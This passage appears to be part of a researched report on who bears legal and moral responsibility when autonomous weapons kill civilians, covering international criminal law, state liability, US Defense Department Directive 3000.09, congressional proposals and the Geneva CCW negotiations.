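Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. So is attacking a military target while knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted such awareness as virtual certainty, so recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

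An honest mistake about the facts, even a careless one, is a defence if it means that the person lacked the required intent. So the operator at level 1 who really believed that the bus was carrying soldiers has not committed a crime that the ICC can punish, but an operator who saw children get on and fired anyway has. At level 1, prosecutors therefore have a person whose knowledge they can examine, though that person may not be guilty.

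Other courts have set a lower standard. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians.

The choice between these standards matters a great deal at level 5. If the drone's errors are independent of one another, the chance that it will take at least one bus for a troop carrier is:

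*chance = 1 − 0.98^(number of buses that pass)*

| Buses that pass during the mission | Chance of at least one mistake |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 6% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 200 | 98% |

If 200 buses pass, a commander who has read the manual can be nearly certain that the drone will target a bus. If 30 pass, launching the drone looks reckless, but a mistake is far from certain. In the second case, the commander might be guilty under the standard in the Galić case but not under the ICC's.

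Suppose an officer at level 3 approves 100 proposed attacks without looking at them, knowing that about one in ten is wrong. The officer can be almost sure that some of the targets are civilian, but does not know which. It is unsettled whether a court would treat this as knowledge that any particular attack would hit civilians. At level 4, the attack goes ahead without any action by the operator, and the Rome Statute has no general rule that makes a failure to act a crime. Prosecutors would probably look instead at whoever switched on the mode that attacks by default.

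Developers are even harder to convict. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that sells flawed software rarely wants it to kill civilians. Victims could sue the company, but in the United States a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military contractors from many claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The drone's maker would have helped to protect itself by printing the error rate in the manual.

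National military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. In the American armed forces, for example, negligent dereliction of duty is an offence. National law matters because the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, although the court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

### What a commander must answer for

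Commanders are responsible for their own orders, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute also makes them responsible for some crimes by their subordinates. For a military commander, prosecutors have to show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
- the commander knew about it, or should have known, before or while it happened;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation;
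- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

"Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and in the bus case probably nobody did. An operator at level 3 who approved the strike in good faith committed no crime, so there was none for the commander to prevent. At level 5 there may be no subordinate involved. The drone cannot commit a crime, because the ICC tries only human beings and a drone has no intentions in the legal sense.

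A commander who carelessly failed to supervise a soldier can go to prison if the soldier deliberately shoots the passengers, but a commander who carelessly failed to supervise a drone that killed them may have committed no international crime. Some lawyers want to close this gap by treating the weapon as a subordinate, but then a court would have to decide what it means for software to commit a war crime. It seems simpler to judge the commander's own decision to launch, and to let courts convict commanders for recklessness.

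A commander might try to avoid blame by choosing a drone that never reports what it hits. A court should not accept ignorance as an excuse if the commander arranged it.

Convictions are not easy to secure even under a low standard. The ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, in 2016 for crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him two years later, by three votes to two. The majority held in part that the trial court had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops from another country.

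### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for the attack on the bus even if every person involved is innocent. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation. Anything a soldier does as part of the armed forces is attributable to the state, even if the soldier disobeys orders. The decision to launch a drone is attributable in the same way, so the level of control makes no difference at this step. States accepted the basic principle for autonomous weapons in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). (The GGE is the Group of Governmental Experts, the forum for the Geneva talks, and LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

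The second condition is harder to meet. Attackers only have to verify a target as far as is feasible, so a state that took reasonable care may have broken no rule even though civilians died. At level 1, lawyers would argue about whether the operator could have watched for another ten minutes. At level 5, they would argue about whether anyone should have launched this drone over a bus route. That question is probably easier to answer because the state's own documents would record the error rate and the area.

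Victims seeking compensation usually can't sue a foreign state in their own courts over its military operations, and an international court can hear a case only if the state consents. States often pay without accepting that they did anything unlawful. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, which the Vincennes had shot down nearly eight years earlier, but it did not admit legal liability.

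### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that title, which concerned learning machines in general and not just weapons. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considered whether to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. Put together, the two arguments run as follows:

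1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or prevent.
3. So when it causes a wrongful death in this way, it is unfair to blame its makers or its users.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible for the death.
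6. An army may fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to use such machines as weapons.

Matthias argued for the first half. Sparrow added the points about punishment and just war. He also compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can kill but whom it seems wrong to hold fully responsible.

Premise 2 is the weakest because it does not distinguish between foreseeing a particular harm and foreseeing the general risk of it. The commander in the level 5 case could not foresee that the drone would attack this bus at this moment, but did know that it mistakes one bus in 50 for a troop carrier and that buses used the road. People are often responsible for harms they could foresee only in this general way. For example, a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible, even though the driver could not have known which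 child would step into the road.

Many lawyers and military officers prefer the reply that a commander who uses a weapon without being able to predict what it will do is to blame for using it. This works well when the danger was known or the commander did not bother to find out, but not when careful testing missed the flaw. Suppose the software fails only when a low sun shines through a bus's windows, and neither the developer nor the army had any reason to test for this. Nobody then deserves blame, just as nobody does when a well-maintained lorry's brakes fail. This gap in responsibility exists, but it is much smaller than the argument implies.

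In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed filling this gap by making states liable for the harm autonomous weapons cause, regardless of fault. She argued that the weapons could cause serious violations of the law of war without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. Space law has a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one proves negligence. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

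A similar rule would help the families on the bus at every level, since they would not have to find out who did what. It would also give ministries a reason to test weapons properly, though perhaps a weak one. The settlement for Flight 655 came to about $213,000 for each person killed. At that rate, the mission on which 30 buses pass would cost the state about $2.9 million on average, which a large military could easily afford. Money also doesn't satisfy people who want a guilty person to face justice, and states that expect to use many of these weapons have little reason to agree to pay.

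Another reply is that people already get away with wrongful attacks in which a human chose the target. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

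These cases show that keeping a human in control does not ensure accountability, but they do not justify making it even harder to achieve. Investigators at Kunduz could question the crew about what it had seen and believed, and could have brought charges if the crew had recognised the hospital. After an attack by a level 5 drone, investigators could question only people who never saw the building.

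### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that too much blame falls on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the operator.

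Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Many people blamed the operators, although a light in the control room had misled them about whether a valve was closed. In a more recent parallel, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame, but the company had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that was usually right.

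Operators are most likely to be blamed unfairly at levels 3 and 4. At levels 1 and 2, the operator usually has real choices, so it is fairer to blame them for a careless one. At level 5, there is no operator to blame. At level 3, the operator's approval is recorded with a name and a time, but the pressure to approve quickly may not be recorded. Automation bias makes a wrong approval more likely, but in an inquiry it can look like laziness. At level 4, the operator is accused of failing to stop the drone, although they had 15 seconds to do so while watching five others.

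Everyone else benefits from this arrangement. The developer can point out that a human made the final decision, the commander can cite an order requiring careful review, and the state can claim it keeps humans in control. At least in Hawley's account, an Army board followed this pattern when it recommended reprimanding the officer who directed the Patriot batteries before the F/A-18 shootdown.

In such cases, safety investigators can apply the substitution test by asking whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same position. If most trained operators would have approved the strike on the bus when given 20 seconds to decide, punishing this one would not prevent the next strike. The inquiry should then examine who set that time limit.

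### Tracking and tracing

In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that apply to everyone involved in making and using a system. They argue that control depends on the link between what a system does and human reasons, so people can have control without steering the system directly.

The first condition is tracking. The whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it, must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. Here, the test is whether the attack would have been stopped because the bus had returned to civilian use and was no longer carrying soldiers.

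The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

An attack's level does not by itself determine which conditions it meets. The level 1 attack fails the tracking condition, because the operator relied on Monday's report and would have fired no matter who was on the bus. A level 5 drone that breaks off whenever it detects a bus of any kind would come closer to meeting that condition. But the level 1 attack probably meets the tracing condition, since the operator understood the weapon and what firing it would do. At level 3, an operator who does not know the error rate cannot meet the tracing condition, even if their name is on the approval, though the commander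 who read the manual might.

This makes tracing a good defence against moral crumple zones, because an army cannot satisfy it just by naming someone as responsible for each attack. The conditions are much less useful to a court, because they do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count when a commander and a humanitarian lawyer disagree. For example, they do not establish whether a drone that recognises 49 buses in 50 is reliable enough.

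### What investigators can find afterwards

All of these judgements depend on evidence, and the levels leave different kinds behind.

| Level | Useful records | What may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Video, radio traffic and the report the operator relied on | Why the operator believed the report |
| 2 | The list as it appeared on the screen, and which entries the operator opened | Vehicles and facts that the software left out |
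| 3 | The proposal, the time it was on the screen, and the approval | Whether the operator examined the target |
| 4 | The alert, the countdown and the state of the radio link | Whether the operator agreed, was distracted or never saw the alert |
| 5 | The launch order, the search area, the software version and any stored sensor data | The final pictures, if the drone destroyed itself without sending them |

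The record at level 3 clearly shows who approved the attack, but it is poor evidence of who was to blame. To judge that, investigators would also need to know how many proposals the operator had handled that day and how often anyone in the unit rejected one. Good records can also disprove a crew's account. The crew of the Vincennes reported that the airliner was diving, and that report might have stood without the ship's data tapes.

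Records from inside the software would help separate the developer's mistakes from the user's. In a chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO collection edited by Williams and Scharre, the engineer Tom Keeley suggests building systems so that people can audit how the systems reached a decision, both in testing and after an accident. Such an audit could reveal whether the drone attacked the bus because of its shape or because Monday's report was still in the database.

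But the armed force that carried out the attack usually holds the records, and it may have both good and bad reasons to keep them secret. At the end of the Geneva talks in September 2026, Türkiye said that nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Outside investigators might need that code and data to explain why the drone mistook a bus for a troop carrier.

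### What states agreed in Geneva about responsibility

The Geneva talks have produced several versions of a text on who must answer for these weapons. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains five paragraphs on the subject:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.
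- States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".
- States should provide interfaces that people can understand, instructions that comply with the law, and training in what the weapons can and cannot do.
- States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction.
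- States must have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, and for acting on the results.

The first paragraph would prevent a state from blaming the drone for the attack on the bus, but it does not settle which person to blame. The second could do harm if a state took it too literally. When careful people make an honest mistake, there may be no individual who deserves punishment, but a state under pressure to punish someone could blame the operator because the operator's name is on the approval. The third paragraph is the best protection against this because it concerns what operators can see and understand. However, the draft says only "should" there, while it uses "must" for individual accountability. The draft does not mention compensation for victims.

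Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, addressed the "human chain" wording in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). It stressed that chains of command and control will and must always be human, and argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a similar point from Panama, which said in September that states need the concept of human control to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a violation. The United Kingdom warned in the same session against looking for responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life, because this could overlook other controls that help to keep attacks lawful.

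Late in the talks, the chair changed one reference to the chain of command and control. According to a United Nations transcript, the aim was to refer more specifically to the personnel who control the systems, who may not be the people in the broader chain of command. This distinction could matter in the case of the bus, because a contractor who updates the drone's target profile overnight may have more influence over the attack than the colonel who signs the launch order.

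On 3 September, the chair also softened two of the later paragraphs to reflect states' differing legal obligations. The chair said one of them now contained only what was needed, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters" (United Nations transcript). This was probably the paragraph on investigations. If so, states weakened the paragraph that would have done most to produce the evidence the others depend on.

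A requirement that people be able to trace what a weapon did was added to the draft and then removed. The December draft did not include one, and observers raised the omission in January, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). By July, the draft required the operation and functioning of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep this. The final report dropped all four terms, as well as references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. Without the references to design and development, the report gives less guidance on the responsibility of a developer who leaves the date off a target list.

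According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, states adopted the final report by consensus, and the chair told a later meeting that it still included measures on responsibility and accountability. These measures are not binding, and Türkiye said it understood each "must" as restating only the duties a state already had. For now, the families on the bus would have to rely on the criminal law and rules of state responsibility that applied before the talks began.

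## What United States policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on human control over weapons and the source of the three US categories. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that its purpose was to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued the directive in January 2023, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that its core had not changed.

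The directive does not ban any level of control, even Sharkey's level 5, although the Congressional Research Service notes that many news reports have claimed otherwise. The directive sets a general standard for every weapon it covers and also requires senior officials to review some of the autonomous ones.

### The standard

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it by hand or approve each target. For example, a commander could meet the standard by checking that a stretch of desert is empty of civilians and then sending a drone to hunt tanks there for 20 minutes.

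Several more specific rules give the standard some substance:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, including which actions are theirs and which are the machine's.
- The armed forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes to the software.
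- They must certify that operators have had training in what the weapon can do and in exercising appropriate judgement.

These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The directive sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong thing. Developers must reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which under the directive does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Officials would have to decide whether a drone that mistakes one bus in 50 for a troop carrier is acceptable.

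### Which weapons need senior approval

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon unless it is exempt. The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and the main ones cover defence against attacks by military equipment rather than by people.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A missile fired at a tank that an operator has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
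| A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | It defends people against a sudden or mass attack |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed patrol boat | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| A device that jams enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| A supervised sentry gun that picks out and shoots people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only materiel |
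| A drone that searches for tanks and attacks them | Yes | It is autonomous and not defensive |
| A drone that can either wait for approval or attack by itself | Yes | It has an autonomous mode, even if crews rarely use it |

A Patriot battery protecting a base would probably be exempt from the senior review for the same reason as the ship's gun. So even if the review had existed in 2003, it probably would not have covered the weapon that killed three friendly airmen that year. The rules on testing and training would have applied, and the inquiries found many of the problems in those areas.

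An approved weapon may need a new review if developers substantially change its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets, or expect different enemy countermeasures. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. This formally bars them from turning a supervised defensive gun into an offensive one just by changing an order.

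### The review, step by step

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them without approval. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The Army can ask a working group of policy officials, lawyers, testers and engineers whether the drone needs a review and what problems it might raise.
2. Before formal development begins, the Army sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy. For the largest programs, formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B.
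3. Three officials must approve the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. The Army develops and tests the drone.
5. Before units receive it for operational use, three officials must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.
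6. Once the drone is in service, the Army watches for changes in its software or surroundings that call for more tests.

The first approval rests mostly on designs and plans, while the second requires evidence.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgement | The design makes appropriate judgement possible | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
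| Reliability | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Unintended attacks | The design limits time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | Tests have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Failures and tampering | The design reduces the chance and cost of both | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in use, data and surroundings |
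| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | The planned use is consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

These are sensible checks, and the one on reprogramming addresses the danger, emphasised by Scharre, that identical weapons can all repeat the same mistake. Their weakness is that everyone who signs works for the department that wants the weapon. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are. Congress gets more information because the Pentagon has to send the congressional defense committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029.

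In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior review can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The directive does not define "urgent" or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver lifts only the senior review, so the general standard, the testing rules and the legal review requirement still apply. Under the 2026 defense authorisation act, the Pentagon must notify Congress whenever it grants a waiver.

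### Why officials leave "appropriate" undefined

The United States officially explained the term "appropriate" in a paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018. The paper called the term flexible because the right amount of human judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. This reasoning has considerable merit because a ship under missile attack and a drone searching for trucks near a town need very different rules.

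But this only explains why the Pentagon has not chosen one level for everything. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules also vary with the mission, yet they specify a minimum for each kind. The Pentagon could publish a similar list, or at least some examples of weapons that leave people too little judgement, but the directive contains neither. Flexibility has another advantage for the Pentagon. Its officials have said that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and a published minimum would make that harder.

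Human Rights Watch objected in 2013 that officials could waive the review and that the directive bound only the Defense Department, not agencies such as the CIA. The lack of a definition of "appropriate" is a deeper problem, because almost any amount of human involvement could qualify if the officials who sign are satisfied. The reviewers may well apply the word strictly, but no outsider can hold them to that, and their successors could apply it loosely without changing the text.

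### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. It prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and in late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

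Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that current AI models were too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human involved. He said the company had offered to help with research on making them more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

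The next day, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts the use of its products in military contracts. The war with Iran began a day later, with Claude still running in Maven. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March, a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Both rulings were interim, and later decisions may have changed the position.

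OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Its published wording allowed all lawful uses, except independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Since the directive requires judgement rather than control, this exception may rule out very little. OpenAI also argued that its models would run only on cloud servers, and so could not power a weapon that has to work without a connection. That is a much stronger barrier for a drone than for headquarters software that picks targets for other weapons.

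The Pentagon had a reasonable point. A supplier that can withdraw a model in the middle of an operation could endanger the soldiers who depend on it, and voters have no say in a company's terms of use. But the Pentagon's assurance about autonomous weapons rested on a policy it was free to change, and just over three months later the president ordered the department to rewrite it.

### The update ordered in June 2026

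Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

The memorandum leaves most of the update's content open. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the administration's wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers, while making sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. It's unclear whether a drone that nobody can contact in flight would qualify, since a crew could correct it only between missions.

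The memorandum never uses the words "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors neglect it. It also does not require the Pentagon to drop the existing standard. A classified annex was due by the same deadline, so some of the new rules may be secret.

Searches in December 2026 found no updated directive and no official announcement of one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publicity. Readers can confirm which version is in force in its online register of directives. By law, the Pentagon must inform the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

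NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position on suppliers general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but a company that refuses certain uses would be an obvious candidate for losing its contracts.

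### Proposals in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) asked for answers by 26 June to six questions:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on the recommendations of targeting software?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allies' bases and airspace?
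- How is it balancing speed against the danger that an enemy will manipulate the weapons?
- What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Have allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in their territory or crossing it?
- Which staff are responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm?

The second and third questions raise military reasons for caution. If an enemy tricked an American drone into striking a town near an American base, the host country might close the base, which would help the enemy more than shooting down the drone.

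Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to put firmer requirements into law. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines as informed human agency to understand the setting in which the weapon operates, to supervise or stop it, and to ensure that its use is lawful. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon able to attack without supervision, testers would have to try to jam and deceive it, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would then have to certify it. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how the weapon selected targets, and build a central repository of failures and near misses modelled on those used in aviation safety.

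The certification would give real power to an official whose job is to find faults. But the requirement that people can intervene applies only "when appropriate given system design", and the detailed design rules apply only as far as practicable. Like the wording it would replace, the bill does not define "appropriate". This matters most for weapons that cannot receive commands, because a manufacturer that left out the radio receiver to save weight could argue that intervention was not appropriate for that design.

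The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of Kelly's bill in its version of the annual defense authorisation act, which it finished drafting on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's main provisions. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added requirements for supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, manual control as a fallback, and records of how the weapon chose targets. The draft would create an incident repository and write the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by reissuing a directive. It would also forbid the use of autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid their use to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have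 banned.

The committee did not try to stop lethal autonomous weapons, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. That probably helped win the Republican majority's support for rules drafted mainly by Democrats.

The House passed its own version of the act on 22 July, and on 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The committee did not state in its announcement whether the negotiated text keeps the June provisions on human judgement. They should count as a committee's proposal until someone confirms that they are in the final text. The compromise does not become law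 until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Staff to carry out the checks

These rules depend on people with the time and skill to apply them. At both stages of the senior review, officials must check that a weapon using AI is consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the division overseeing that plan had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished as of April.

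A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. The GAO recommended dealing with the staff shortage and giving the council a formal charter. The division's empty posts make it more likely that reviewers will check a weapon against principles that nobody has turned into practical tests. They do not mean that unsafe weapons got through, because the division does not approve weapons itself.

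Both Kelly's bill and the Senate committee's draft would give the testing office more work, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds, as the Arms Control Association points out. If the office has too few testers, its certificate would add little protection.

The Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set the timetable, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to build and sustain uncrewed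 forces quickly, cheaply and in large numbers.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate committee's June draft provided for a combatant command for robotics. The Arms Control Association says the draft would require the command, while a Senate Armed Services Committee summary says it would permit it. The memo suggests that if Congress does not act, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

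Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include developing and buying its own weapons. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit weapons for senior approval. Unless the Pentagon extends that requirement to the new command, it may be unclear who has to submit a drone that the command develops for itself.

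## What the Geneva talks have agreed and left open

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In September 2026, they agreed on a text that describes lethal autonomous weapons and how people should control them, but does not rule out any of Sharkey's five levels.

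### How the Convention works

The Convention contains general rules, and its protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An agreement on autonomous weapons could become another protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In the 1990s they could agree only to restrict anti-personnel landmines. States that wanted a ban negotiated one elsewhere, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The CCW's main advantage is that all three belong to it. The Netherlands' submission *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* counts 128 parties, including all major military powers.

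The Group of Governmental Experts began its work in 2017. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), states instructed the group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to write the contents of an agreement before anyone had decided whether it would be a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" over three years and 30 days of formal meetings.

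### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The advocacy group Article 36 began promoting "meaningful human control" a year before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. The phrase spread partly because it was vague. Governments could support it without naming a weapon they would give up, whether they wanted a person to approve every strike or were satisfied with a careful decision at launch.

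Vague terms are hard to put into a text that every state must accept. The guiding principles that states adopted in 2019 mention human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", but not meaningful human control. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like "appropriate" in the US directive, "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary without setting a minimum.

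Pakistan tried in 2025 to distinguish "judgement" from "control", according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control meant the ability to act on those decisions, for example by stopping an attack or limiting its area in advance. Under these definitions, an operator who sees that a drone is about to hit a bus but cannot stop it can exercise judgement but not control.

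The United States objected to the whole approach. It argued, according to Reaching Critical Will, that human control was a new term, that the law of war did not require it, and that states interpreted it differently. It wanted the group to spell out what existing law requires and which measures help meet those requirements. Its complaint about interpretation was fair, since even supporters of the term disagreed about how much control it implied.

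In the final session, the chair proposed "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". In the United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the new order because the old phrase could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need, and that human judgement is what states must preserve.

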